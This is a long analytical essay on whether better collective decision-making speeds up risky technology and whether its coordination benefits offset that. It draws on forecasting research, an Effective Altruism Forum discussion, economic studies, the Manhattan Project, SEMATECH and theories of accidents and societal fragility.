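# Does better collective decision-making speed up risky technology, and do its coordination gains make up for that?

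## The question and the ideas it rests on

Collective decision-making is how a group, an institution or a whole society forms beliefs, chooses what to do and carries out its choices. People who try to improve it mostly expect to make the world safer, since a society that forecasts, plans and cooperates well should avoid more disasters. But that society should also be better at inventing and building technologies, some of which could cause disasters. Researchers who study long-term risk have not settled which effect is larger.

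Suppose a team builds a forecasting tool that collects probability estimates from many people and merges them into one number, giving more weight to people with good track records. A health ministry uses it to estimate how likely a new strain of influenza is to spread between people within a year, and orders vaccine early if the number is high. A virology laboratory with twenty ideas and money for three experiments uses the same tool to pick the three most likely to work. If the tool works well, the laboratory wastes fewer years on dead ends. Most of what it learns will be harmless or useful, but some of it might show how to make a virus more contagious, and that knowledge would arrive earlier too.

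### How groups can decide better

Forecasting is the best-known method. *Improving decision making in key institutions*, a guide from the social-impact careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, uses as its main example the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Tetlock's team won a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran in 2011. He and his collaborators found that the best forecasters combined many kinds of information rather than extending a single trend, and that the pooled predictions of superforecasters tended to beat even the best individual. Most progress so far has been on well-defined questions about the near future. Nobody has yet shown that forecasters can do much better than chance on vaguer questions, or on events more than a few years away. This is a problem for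 the safety case, because the methods are well suited to predicting whether an experiment will work by next spring, but not whether a technology will endanger the world in twenty years.

A prediction market does the same thing through betting. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays, for example, one dollar if an event happens. If the contract trades at 30 cents, the price implies a chance of roughly 30 per cent, and anyone who thinks the true chance is higher can expect to profit by buying. With many traders, the price should combine what they know. However, the price doesn't show the reasons behind it, and 80,000 Hours warns that a market can also give people a reason to bring about the event they have bet on.

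Groups can also build shared quantitative models. One person estimates how contagious a disease is, another how many people travel, a third how many hospital beds are free, and a program combines the estimates into a range of outcomes that everyone can inspect and dispute.

Other ideas concern the rules for voting and deliberation. Electoral reformers want to replace systems in which the candidate with the most votes wins even without a majority. The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, uses several rounds of questions to build consensus in a group. The best procedure depends on the setting. According to LMU Munich's *How groups make good decisions*, work by Christian List and Franz Dietrich helps to select the most reliable one for a given case, such as an expert panel or a climate forecast.

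The rest of the field is negotiation and the monitoring of agreements. Parties agree on terms, then use inspections or shared data to check that everyone keeps to them. Monitoring changes what people can safely promise one another. A society could get much better at it without getting much better at forecasting, which changes what people know, and the reverse is also possible.

### Decision quality is separate from aims

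Decision quality here means how well a group's decisions serve the aims it already has. None of these methods improves the aims themselves. How far those aims agree with the general good is the group's value alignment, which is separate from decision quality.

Moss, Clayton and Green set out to organise work on institutional decisions within effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good). They borrow a list of six components of decision quality from decision professionals. A group should frame the decision clearly, define its goals, generate options, gather the relevant information, reason soundly from it, and commit to acting on the result. A laboratory that cares only about publishing before its rivals could do well on all six, because the second component doesn't test whether a group's goals are good, only whether they are clear. Moss and colleagues'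 programme covers both decision quality and the alignment of an institution's goals, which they count as a further kind of improvement.

Other writers make much the same distinction. Effective Thesis' *Improving Institutional Decision-making* separates how altruistic an institution's motives are from how competent it is. *Improving the future by influencing actors' benevolence, intelligence, and power* (MichaelA and JustinShovelain, 2020) adds a third quality, power, and proposes judging an action by its effects on all three. In this scheme, a forecasting tool mostly raises its users' intelligence. It may also raise their power, if it helps them get more done, but it leaves their benevolence roughly unchanged. This is why work on technique alone is labelled "value-neutral".

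Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A stable worldwide tyranny might count as an existential catastrophe even if it killed few people, whereas a war that killed millions would not if civilisation recovered. Differential technology development means trying to change the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. For example, a government might pay for rapid vaccine production before engineered viruses become easy to make. The idea matters here because speeding up all technologies equally makes them arrive sooner but in the same order.

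The speed effect is the change in risk when better decisions bring dangerous technologies sooner. The coordination effect is the change in risk when better decisions improve agreement, planning and precaution.

### The case for better institutions

80,000 Hours first published its case for improving institutional decisions in September 2017 and announced it in October. The announcement, *New problem profile* (2017), opened with the American decision to invade Iraq in 2003. US intelligence agencies had called it "highly probable" that Iraq possessed weapons of mass destruction. Policymakers took the phrase to mean near-certainty, though it could as easily have meant 70 or 80 per cent. 80,000 Hours also gave a rival account, in which the government had already decided to invade and that decision shaped the intelligence. Stating probabilities as numbers might have helped if the problem was a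 vague phrase, but leaders who had already settled on war would probably have ignored them.

The original profile, *Improving institutional decision-making* (Whittlestone, 2017), also argued that today's institutions look much like those that failed in the two world wars, while the worst cases they must now prevent are several orders of magnitude larger. This is a good argument for reform, but a large part of that increase came from technology, above all nuclear weapons. If better decisions also speed up technology, then reform widens the gap between what institutions can handle and what they must prevent.

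Better collective decision-making also appealed because it would help with nearly every problem, including problems nobody has noticed yet. But it would also help researchers solve the engineering problems involved in building a dangerous invention.

In the current version of the profile, 80,000 Hours still recommends the work, though with less confidence than it has in some other areas, and guesses that between 100 and 1,000 people work full-time on the kinds it favours most. It lists several objections: nobody is sure which interventions are best, markets may supply some of them anyway, working directly on a particular danger may do more good, bureaucracies resist change, and decision-makers may lack information rather than judgement. It does not include speeding up dangerous technology among the main objections, and the employers it suggests include private companies that create transformative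 technologies, as well as the agencies that regulate them.

One passage from 80,000 Hours comes close to this question. It asks whether building cutting-edge AI models in order to understand them raises or lowers the risk from AI, and says that better ways of answering such questions would be extremely valuable. The passage presents acceleration as something good judgement could help a group avoid, but good judgement might also cause it. The question remains relevant, as 80,000 Hours listed AI-enhanced decision-making among its emerging priorities by August 2026. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* (Qureshi, 2025) had already taken up that subject.

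Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with the long-term future, included both halves of this question as separate entries in a long list of open questions. It asked how speeding up development affects existential risk and what value there is in improving institutions and decision-making. The group did not connect the two, but it did raise the same worry about AI safety work, asking whether such work might accelerate AI and so raise total risk.

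### Drescher's question

In the most direct public attempt to find the weak points, Dawn Drescher asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum on 13 December 2020, *How might better collective decision-making backfire?* (Drescher 2020). She had begun a project to help communities build probabilistic models together in areas without data, using tools such as Squiggle, a language for writing down uncertain estimates. Before investing more work, she wanted to know whether the goal was "robustly beneficial", meaning morally cooperative and good across many plausible worldviews and futures. She set aside whether the project was feasible and whether her time had better uses. She was asking for cases in which such a project succeeds and the success does harm.

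The page drew ten answers, six of them from Drescher. Three answers give reasons why innovation might slow down. Only one, from a contributor called DonyChristie, mentions faster economic and technological growth, and the harms listed there are more meat-eating and more carbon dioxide. Nobody in the thread argued that better decisions would bring a dangerous technology before the world was ready for it.

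Misuse got more attention. Drescher observed that a value-neutral system will also serve unscrupulous people, and argued that it might serve them better. The ethical, legal and cooperative ways of reaching a goal are a subset of all the ways of reaching it, so someone without scruples always has at least as many options. This shows that unscrupulous people start with an advantage, but not that better decision-making enlarges it. Drescher noted that it might not, because a collaborative tool works best with many participants and every extra member of a conspiracy is a potential whistleblower. DonyChristie suggested that misuse need not involve unscrupulous people, since a group convinced of its own goodness might use its improved judgement to act more effectively against people it hates.

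Another concern is the loss of variety. If everyone can easily find the option that looks best on current knowledge, fewer people will try strange ones. EdoArad, a contributor, added that a very successful tool could leave the world with one major way of making decisions, including its subtle flaws, for many years.

Nuño Sempere suggested that a society could use better coordination tools to suppress changes in its values, such as the extension of moral concern to new groups. Drescher warned that collaborative methods require people to state their values in a form others can read and measure, which could make surveillance easier and eventually help an authoritarian government entrench itself. In both cases, too much coordination could create existential risk, so improving agreement does not always make a society safer.

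A few answers fit none of these groups. The neatest is a game that Drescher borrowed from decision theory. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote; otherwise neither gets anything. One player can predict the other perfectly. The other player knows this and writes 9. The predictor foresees the 9 and can do no better than write 1, so being the better forecaster leaves the predictor with less money.

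Only two contributors, Drescher and a user called rorty, gave an overall verdict, and both expected the work to do more good than harm. The others listed dangers, as they had been asked to, without saying how they would weigh them. Two opinions are too few to show what the contributors thought as a group. Drescher said in a later comment that her optimism depended on runaway growth being extremely unlikely (growth in the use of the tool, judging by the remedies she discussed), so that there would always be time to react when something went wrong. There might not be time if technology advanced faster.

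### The argument and the reply

The case for worry needs three premises.

1. Better collective decisions raise a society's technical capability.
2. More capability brings complex and dangerous technologies sooner.
3. Other things equal, the sooner such technologies arrive, the greater the risk.

These premises imply that better collective decision-making raises risk by speeding up risky technology. They leave open whether it also affects risk in other ways, and the reply concerns one of these, improved coordination.

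1. The same improvement in decisions raises coordination, planning and precaution.
2. These lower the risk from any given technology, whenever it arrives.
3. The reduction is larger than whatever the speed effect adds.

If all three hold, better decisions make the world safer on balance. Someone can consistently accept every premise of the worry and the whole reply, so much of the dispute is about how large the effects are.

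Each premise of the worry can fail. A society that makes excellent decisions may still invent slowly because it lacks money or scientists, or has chosen to spend its effort elsewhere. More capability also brings protective technologies sooner, and a capable society might decline to build a dangerous technology. The third premise is less obvious than it looks. An earlier arrival leaves less time to prepare, but it also shortens the world's exposure to whatever dangers the technology would remove.

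On the other side, the first premise of the reply assumes that the gains come together, and they may not. In the thread, Sempere understood better tools to include predictive accuracy, the ability to coordinate and ways of making binding commitments, while Drescher was aiming only at accuracy. She thought some coordination would probably follow anyway, and pointed to programmers who had wanted only to write better software together, but whose systems for tracking changes and faults also improved their coordination. The analogy is plausible but slightly uncomfortable, because the improved coordination helped those programmers produce more software, faster.

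## How better decisions speed up technology

Suppose a laboratory runs research projects that take three years each, and one in four works. Each success takes twelve project-years, nine of them spent on failures. If the staff learn to recognise a failing project after one year and drop it, each success takes six project-years, three for the project that works and one for each of the three that don't. If they also choose better, so that half of the projects they start work, each success takes four. The laboratory then makes discoveries three times as fast with the same people and money. A real laboratory would gain less, because it would sometimes drop a project that would have worked.

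One laboratory can choose and stop projects alone, but other gains require several groups to cooperate. A laboratory that tells others about its failures saves them from repeating the work. Teams can divide a problem into parts, or try rival solutions side by side. Firms that agree on standards, such as the size of a component, can each specialise in one machine or material and trust that it will work with what the others make. A well-run economy also produces more, so it can pay for more research even if researchers' own decisions don't improve.

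### The idea-production equation

Growth economists describe research with an equation for the output of new ideas. With a term for decision quality added, a common form is:

new ideas per year = c × (q × R)^a × A^b

R is research effort, such as the number of researchers, A is the stock of existing ideas, and c is a constant. The exponent a reflects how much researchers duplicate one another's work. If a is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of new ideas, and if a is lower, the number of new ideas less than doubles. The exponent b measures how much existing ideas help people find new ones. In economist Paul Romer's 1990 model, both exponents equal 1.

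The added term, q, stands for decision quality and multiplies research effort, because a group that wastes less work gets more from each researcher. If a is 1, the laboratory that tripled its rate of discovery raised its q from 1 to 3.

How much sooner technologies arrive depends on b. Suppose q rises by 20 per cent, so today's researchers do the work of 20 per cent more people. If the number of researchers grows by 2 per cent a year, society would have reached that level of effort about nine years later. When b is below 1, technology therefore ends up about nine years ahead of its old schedule and stays there. When both exponents are 1 and the number of researchers is constant, ideas grow 20 per cent faster permanently, so the lead keeps widening. A technology due in 60 years arrives in 50, and one due in 120 years arrives in 100.

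The equation counts all ideas alike. A higher q brings vaccines forward as well as weapons.

### Evidence from factories, laboratories and chipmakers

The most careful experiment concerns ordinary management. In 2008, a team of economists randomly divided 17 textile firms near Mumbai, with 28 plants between them, into a treatment group and a control group. Consultants hired by the team spent a month studying each plant and recommending changes, then four more months helping managers in the treatment plants make them. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2017) describes the experiment and what the team found when it returned.

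The consultants promoted 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese firms. Many were ways of using information the plants already had. Before the experiment, 93 per cent of the treatment plants recorded defects in their cloth, but only 29 per cent checked these records daily or by type of defect, and none had a standard way of analysing them and acting on the results. The treatment plants raised their use of the practices by 38 percentage points, and the control plants by 12. Output in the treatment firms rose by 9.4 per cent relative to the control firms. Total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labour, materials and equipment used, rose by 16.6 per cent. Directors with better data could delegate more, and the treatment firms opened more new plants.

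By 2017 both groups had dropped some practices, but the gap between them was still about 20 percentage points. Owners had copied many practices to their other plants, but according to the published version of *Do Management Interventions Last?*, few had spread between firms. Better decision-making may therefore spread slowly through an economy, even when it is profitable.

This experiment measured productivity, not invention, and a firm can weave the same cloth with less waste without inventing anything. The result matters for the speed effect through R, because a richer economy can pay for more research. If a whole economy became 17 per cent more productive and spent the same share of its income on research, its research budget would grow by 17 per cent. The number of researchers would probably grow by less, because their salaries would rise too. Few economies could expect so large a gain,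 since the treatment plants began with only a quarter of the practices in use. Bloom and colleagues also warn that, with so small a sample, chance may have affected the result.

The best evidence on invention itself comes from the American research effort in the Second World War. In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution, and other leading scientists persuaded President Roosevelt to set up a committee to fund and coordinate military research. A year later it became part of a larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which signed more than 2,200 contracts with firms and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 prices. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, collected the records of all these contracts and matched them to US patents.

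They compared "clusters", each consisting of one field of technology in one county. They measured the share of each cluster's 1940s patents that came from OSRD money, then followed patenting from 1930 to 1970. Clusters with high and low shares grew at the same rate before the war but diverged afterwards. Doubling a cluster's OSRD share was associated with 20 per cent more patents by 1960 and 30 per cent more by 1970. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the centre of wartime radar research, annual patents in communications rose nearly thirtyfold during the war and fell back when it ended. By 1965 they were more than ten times their pre-war level.

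Gross and Sampat found that neither patents building directly on OSRD inventions nor later government funding in the same places explained why the effect lasted so long. They think the wartime work gathered enough skilled people, firms and laboratories in one place for growth to continue without help. The whole effect came from counties that were already among the top 5 per cent for patents in the 1930s, so the agency strengthened existing centres of invention rather than creating new ones.

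Some of this growth may have been research moving between counties, since clusters with little OSRD work declined after the war. But in the fields that OSRD funded most heavily, American patenting grew over 50 per cent more than patenting in Britain and France, which suggests a national increase.

The study does measure invention, but it can't separate the effects of good organisation from those of money. OSRD brought researchers, manufacturers and soldiers together, which Gross and Sampat suspect mattered, but it also spent far more on research than the federal government ever had. In the equation, q and R rose at the same time in the same places.

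The semiconductor industry comes closer to showing the effect of coordination without a matching surge of public money. In 1987, after a warning that American chipmakers were losing ground, the US government agreed to pay half the cost of SEMATECH, a research consortium with a budget of $200 million a year. In 1992, its managers set a new goal of having chipmakers introduce a new generation of manufacturing technology every two years instead of about every three (Flamm 2009, *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*).

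The main tool was a shared roadmap, in which chipmakers and their suppliers worked out which technologies the next chips would need and when each had to be ready. They then concentrated research on the "showstoppers", the missing pieces that could hold up everything else. The National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) reports that hundreds of scientists and engineers were involved. A shared roadmap is useful because a chipmaker can't use a new printing machine until someone else has made the right chemicals, and nobody wants to pay for the chemicals before the machine exists.

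The industry's 1994 roadmap assumed three years between generations, but the next generation arrived a year early, and the 1997 roadmap kept to two years. Quality-adjusted microprocessor prices also fell faster, by about 40 per cent a year in 1991–95 and 62 per cent a year in 1995–99. These figures track how fast firms put new technology into production, which is closer to invention than what the Indian results measure. Flamm is careful about the cause, because competition was growing worldwide and firms had their own reasons to hurry. As an official, he had also helped shape US policy on opening SEMATECH to foreign firms, so he was not a detached observer.

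The companies in the industry could coordinate on going faster, but they found it much harder to coordinate on slowing down. Research and new factories were so expensive that people repeatedly called for a longer interval between generations to improve profits. As of 2009 no such slowdown had happened, because any firm that waited risked losing its customers to one that didn't. This suggests that better coordination doesn't necessarily bring restraint.

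### The atomic bomb

Chemists in Germany discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, but American work on it began slowly. In 1939 and 1940, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, academic scientists did most of the research in university laboratories, mainly with money from private foundations. James Conant, a senior research administrator, wanted to put the uranium project aside until after the war.

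A British assessment changed this. In spring 1940 Britain had set up a group of scientists, code-named the MAUD Committee, to study whether a bomb was possible, and by July 1941 they had concluded that it was. According to the US Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report*, they estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, would be enough for an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry the weapon, and that it could be ready in about two years. Bush received a draft of their report that July, days after a report from an American scientific committee had disappointed him.

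The information almost had no effect. Lyman Briggs, who led the American uranium committee, had also received reports from the British. According to the Nuclear Museum, the physicist Mark Oliphant visited Briggs and found that he had put the reports in his safe without showing them to his committee. Oliphant went to see Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley, who helped get his message to Bush.

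Conant changed his mind in September. The Nuclear Museum's *Moving Forward* (2014) quotes him as saying that if such a weapon was going to be made, "we must do it first". Bush had asked another American committee to check the British conclusions, but he did not wait for it to finish before taking the matter to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941 (Department of Energy, *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*).

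The Americans changed their priority because a group of experts had made a good forecast and people the president trusted acted on it, not because of a new discovery or a larger American budget. The forecast was wrong in important ways. The bomb took four years, not two. The committee also recommended separating uranium-235 by gaseous diffusion and dismissed the alternatives, including plutonium, a different bomb material. The Americans eventually used plutonium and two of the other dismissed methods. But the committee was right that a bomb could be built in time to affect the war, which the Americans had been undecided about.

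They coped with the remaining errors by pursuing several methods at once. Lenfle (2011) reconstructs their reasoning in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*. In spring 1942 Conant saw five promising ways to produce the material. He warned Bush that dropping some of them might mean unknowingly choosing a slower one, when any of them was likely to be delayed by six months or a year. That October General Leslie Groves, the project's new director, asked scientists how accurately they knew the amount of material a bomb would need. They said within a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer who must be ready for between ten and a thousand guests.

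He therefore had his staff pursue uranium and plutonium together, with more than one method of separating uranium and more than one bomb design. They also designed factories before the research behind them was complete. By spring 1944 this approach had nearly failed. The preferred design was a "gun" that fired one piece of material into another. It could work with uranium, but no method was enriching uranium enough. Plutonium turned out to be unsuitable for the gun because it would start reacting too early, and the project had no workable alternative design for it.

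Groves and Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, recovered by using what the side projects had produced. Oppenheimer suggested another separation method, thermal diffusion, which the project had passed over but the Navy had kept working on. It worked poorly by itself, but the slightly enriched uranium it produced could feed the other plants. The production committee then linked three separation methods in a chain. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer took two weeks to move most of the staff to the backup design, implosion, which crushes a ball of plutonium with explosives. They tested the design on 16 July 1945. Lenfle thinks that with less time pressure the managers would probably have done more basic research first, and that the bomb would then have arrived years later.

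In June 1942 Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, met the country's nuclear physicists to look for new weapons. Werner Heisenberg, who led their work, was sceptical that a bomb was feasible. Germany then dropped the idea, according to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*. Research on a reactor continued on a modest scale. The Nuclear Museum notes that German scientists never achieved a chain reaction, had no way to enrich uranium and never seriously considered plutonium.

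Historians disagree about why Nazi Germany did not build an atomic bomb. One explanation is that the state was too disorganised, because Hitler kept its offices divided and competing so that he could settle their disputes himself. An article on HistoryNet accepts that this made a German Manhattan Project harder, but objects that Wernher von Braun obtained huge sums for ballistic missiles under the same regime. PBS's *Nazis and the Bomb* compares the scale of the rocket programme to that of the Manhattan Project. If that comparison is right, neither disorganisation nor a simple lack of resources is a full explanation, because Germany managed and funded one project of that size. The historian Mark Walker instead argues that German scientists did what they could, but that leaders who thought they were winning gave a new wonder weapon low priority.

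On the American side, it is just as hard to separate the effect of good decisions from the effect of resources. Wellerstein's *The Manhattan Project* describes a combination of scientific expertise, industrial production and military coordination. When Groves had one good method and one promising one, his rule was to build both. This was good judgement under uncertainty, but only a country with spare industrial capacity could follow it. Organisation allowed the Americans to finish sooner by spending more, and neither organisation nor money would have been enough alone.

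The two countries' forecasts were surprisingly similar. Speer recalled being told that production would take at least two years even with maximum support, which is close to the MAUD estimate. The Americans started their project because of a two-year forecast that the Germans treated as a reason to stop. Given how long the bomb took the Americans, the German decision may have been correct for a government that needed weapons soon. Good decision-making includes stopping projects that won't finish in time, and in this case that held back a dangerous technology.

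Better knowledge might have slowed the Americans too. They hurried largely because they feared a German bomb, and learned only as the war ended that Germany had never been close to building one. By then the American bomb was almost ready, and after the war governments failed to agree on international control of it. A good forecast of what was physically possible had sped the project up, but knowing how little progress Germany had made would have removed one of the main reasons to hurry. The effect of better forecasting can therefore depend as much on which questions a group learns to answer as on how well it answers them.

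### Could better judgement slow invention?

Drescher's discussion, described in the previous section, contains three arguments that better decisions slow innovation. If they are right, better decisions speed up technology less than they seem to, or even slow it, though slower innovation would also delay protective technologies.

The argument from overconfidence is that people start difficult projects because they overestimate their chances. Drescher cites Luke Muehlhauser, a writer on rationality, who warns that many people may need both overconfidence and a reluctance to abandon what they have already invested in to stay motivated. She adds that she is only mildly overconfident herself, and that her projects usually feel like long shots to her. A community that learned to judge its chances accurately might lose motivation and break up.

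This is plausible but rests on little more than a common belief about entrepreneurs and one person's account of her own motivation. The German decision of June 1942 fits it, since a discouraging forecast helped to end the project. The American project fits less well. Groves wrote that he and his colleagues always assumed success long before they had real grounds for it, yet they were aware of how little they knew and built backups for nearly everything, so they could act as if a method would work without believing it would.

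Accurate odds could also discourage founders more than investors. An investor who knows that a venture has a one-in-twenty chance of success should still back it if success pays a hundred times the stake, because the average return is five times the stake and the investor can spread money over many such ventures. A founder usually has only one venture, and it will probably fail, so fewer people might start one if they knew the odds.

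The second argument, from the contributor rorty, is that a good tool might reduce variety. If fewer people try strange options, best practice improves more slowly. Rorty's example was management, where most organisations would gain from the basics but progress comes from people trying ideas that seem unlikely to work.

The Manhattan Project gives this some support. Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020) quotes a paper by Lenfle and a co-author, who point out that the projects to build the atomic bomb and the first ballistic missiles broke the rule that each phase should be finished before the next begins. Experienced project managers in their seminars reacted with distaste when they heard how these projects were really run. If such managers had controlled the wartime project, they might have insisted on an orderly plan and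 finished too late. This seminar anecdote doesn't measure how much innovation standard methods have prevented.

Other evidence points the other way. American chipmakers agreed on one roadmap and sped up, although nobody can know what they might have found by pursuing other directions. In the clusters that OSRD funded most heavily, patenting became less concentrated in a single dominant company over the following decades, so a coordinated push led to more variety among inventors. The Indian firms hardly copied one another, which makes rapid convergence on best practice seem unlikely, at least there.

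Drescher's own argument is that pooling everyone's judgement would tend to cancel out strange opinions, both the unusually right and the unusually wrong. She suggests that the unusually right ones may do more good than the unusually wrong ones do harm. She gives Isaac Newton as an example, since his bad ideas seem to have had little effect compared with his good ones.

If one of ten reviewers gives a research proposal a 90 per cent chance of success and the other nine give it 5 per cent, the average is 13.5 per cent. A funding body that backs only the proposals with the highest averages will turn it down. Drescher offers no data on how often such proposals succeed, so it's hard to say whether averaging rejects many good ideas or mostly bad ones.

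The problem also lies in how the funding body uses the average, which a group that decides well could change. In the 1950s, economists at the RAND Corporation criticised the US Air Force for running research too centrally. They argued for starting several designs and dropping the weaker ones later, which was often cheaper because early estimates were so unreliable. They found that the benefit of adding another design fell quickly after three or four. A funding body could follow this advice by using averages for most of its budget and keeping the rest for proposals that one reviewer strongly believes in.

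## Why more complex technology can be more fragile

A society that invents faster ends up with more technology, and some of it is harder to understand than what it replaced. Complicated machines may fail in ways their designers did not foresee. People may come to depend on many systems so closely connected that a failure in one spreads to the rest. A discovery may also be ruinous even if every machine works as intended. Better collective decision-making affects each of these dangers differently.

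### Accidents nobody can foresee

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. His encyclopedia entry on the theory, *Accidents, Normal*, starts from the fact that nothing people build is perfect. Engineers add alarms and backups that handle most single failures, but accidents can still happen when two or more small failures interact in a way no designer expected.

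Perrow sorts systems by two properties. In an interactively complex system, the parts can affect one another in unplanned ways. In a tightly coupled system, a fault spreads before anyone can step in. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers can understand why it is failing even if they can't stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow calls accidents in such systems "normal" because they result from how the system is built, though they may be rare.

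The accident at Three Mile Island began when two pumps that helped cool the reactor stopped. The cause was probably a false signal from a leak of perhaps a cup of water, according to Ohio University's *Book Review* of Perrow's book. Emergency pumps started automatically, but maintenance workers had left their valves closed two days earlier, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have warned the operators. The reactor shut itself down, but the fuel kept producing heat. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open. The control panel showed only that the signal to close had been sent, so the operators thought the valve was shut. All four failures happened within thirteen seconds.

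Cooling water was now escaping. According to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, no instrument showed how much water covered the reactor core, so the staff relied on the water level in a connected tank, the pressurizer. That level was high even though the core was losing water. A full tank can't absorb pressure shocks, so standard procedure was to keep it from filling up. The operators therefore cut the flow of emergency water. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents* reports that at one stage more than 800 gallons a minute were leaving the cooling system and 50 were going in.

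The valve stayed open for 140 minutes, and more than half of the core melted. Perrow thinks the whole core might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what the others had missed. The operators could easily have handled any one of the four failures on its own, and three of the four had happened before.

Perrow concluded that people should abandon, shrink or redesign the systems that could kill hundreds at once, because trying harder would not be enough. More safeguards may not help, because they add complexity. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown, according to the publisher's summary of Perrow's *Normal Accidents*. He also described a dilemma about who should make decisions in systems that are both tightly coupled and complex. Tight coupling calls for central control, since events move fast and only the people at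 the top can see the whole system, but complexity calls for local control, since only the operators are close enough to work out a strange combination of faults.

Another group of researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts at Berkeley, studied US aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. These organisations seemed to have escaped this dilemma, as they ran hazardous systems with few serious failures. On a carrier, officers follow the normal chain of command in quiet periods. When flight operations get busy, decisions pass to whoever knows the job best, and even a junior sailor can halt a landing. According to high-reliability theory, which grew out of this work, such records come from constant training, learning from mistakes and a concern for safety at every level.

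The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system. *Accidents, Normal* reports that high-reliability theory did worse, because the organisations protected their own interests, trained people ineffectively and often failed to learn from accidents. Perrow wrote this summary and was a party to the dispute, so it is not neutral. But the high-reliability researchers chose organisations that already had good records, so their studies show that reliability is possible, not that an ordinary company could copy it.

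Perrow also concedes that Chernobyl, the loss of the Challenger space shuttle, the Exxon Valdez oil spill and the deadly gas leak at Bhopal in India were not normal accidents, because people made large, avoidable mistakes in each case. Better decisions might therefore have prevented several of the worst industrial disasters of the 1980s. Technology also does not always become more complex as it advances. The jet engine is simpler in Perrow's sense than the piston engine, and he says almost all systems that began as both complex and tightly coupled have since become less so.

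### Do safer systems invite more risk?

If good management halves the chance of an accident at each chemical plant, and the number of plants in the country then triples, the country should expect 50 per cent more accidents. Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risk when protection improves. If it is strong enough, good decision-making makes each system safer without making society safer.

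American nuclear power may be an example. *Accidents, Normal* describes how the industry adopted a reactor design that the navy used in a smaller, safer form, and scaled it up to an unsafe size to save money. The navy's success may have made the larger version look acceptable, although the savings alone could explain the decision.

Most of the measured evidence on whether people respond to safety measures by taking more risks comes from roads. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American car safety rules had not reduced total deaths, because drivers took more risks and some of the harm shifted to pedestrians. In a later experiment in Munich, taxi drivers whose cars had anti-lock brakes drove more aggressively than colleagues without them, and had about as many accidents. But a 2003 study of American seat-belt laws by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that belts saved lives, with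 no significant sign of more careless driving. Riskier driving therefore seems to cancel the benefits of some safety measures and barely reduce those of others. The effect may be stronger for brakes because drivers can feel the improvement and use it to go faster.

Flood protection is closer to the decisions of a whole society. In the 1940s the geographer Gilbert White noticed that American flood losses were still rising despite heavy spending on protection, partly because people kept building on flood plains. A levee stops ordinary floods, so a town grows behind it, and a flood high enough to come over the top then hits houses where there used to be fields.

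The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2025) makes a related argument in *ASI existential risk* that work on making AI systems controllable also makes them easier to sell, which speeds up the development of more powerful ones. His argument is plausible, but he doesn't measure the effect. The road studies cover individuals, and White's flood losses have several causes. None of these sources shows how often well-run institutions choose riskier technologies because they trust their own competence.

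### Growing dependence

Complexity can also make a society fragile without any especially dangerous machine. In his 1988 book *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, the anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued that societies solve problems by adding complexity, such as new officials, specialists and rules. Each addition takes labour and energy. People tend to use the easiest and most effective solutions first, so later ones require more effort and achieve less. Eventually a society uses so much of its labour and energy to keep itself going that it has little left for an emergency.

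Rome was one of his main cases. Plunder covered the cost of its early conquests. After the empire stopped expanding, it had to pay for its army and administration out of each year's harvest. Emperors put less silver in the coins and later raised taxes, until many farmers had little reason to care whether the empire survived.

Better decisions could help, since a government that saw its returns from complexity falling might simplify in time. But a society that is good at finding solutions may also keep adding them for longer, which could hide the problem. Tainter accepted that a new source of energy can make complexity sustainable again, so collapse is not inevitable. His theory is hard to test because historians have no agreed way to measure complexity or its returns.

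In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, David Manheim raises a similar worry about modern technology. A traditional farm needed a family, a blacksmith and draught animals, and the family could often borrow from a neighbour if something went wrong. A modern farm may need satellites, computer chips, internet access and remote servers. If those servers fail, a dairy farmer may not know how much feed is in stock.

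Manheim gives a simple formula for a system that needs all of its parts. If part i fails with probability Fᵢ, and the failures are independent, then:

chance that the system fails = 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − Fₙ)

With three parts that each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, the system has about a 3 per cent chance of failing. With fifty such parts, the chance is 39 per cent.

If each of the fifty parts has a backup that is equally reliable and fails independently, the system's chance of failing drops to about 0.5 per cent. But backups may not fail independently. Carmakers bought metallic paint from several suppliers to protect themselves, but after the 2011 tsunami in Japan they discovered that all of those suppliers bought their pigment from one factory, which had shut down.

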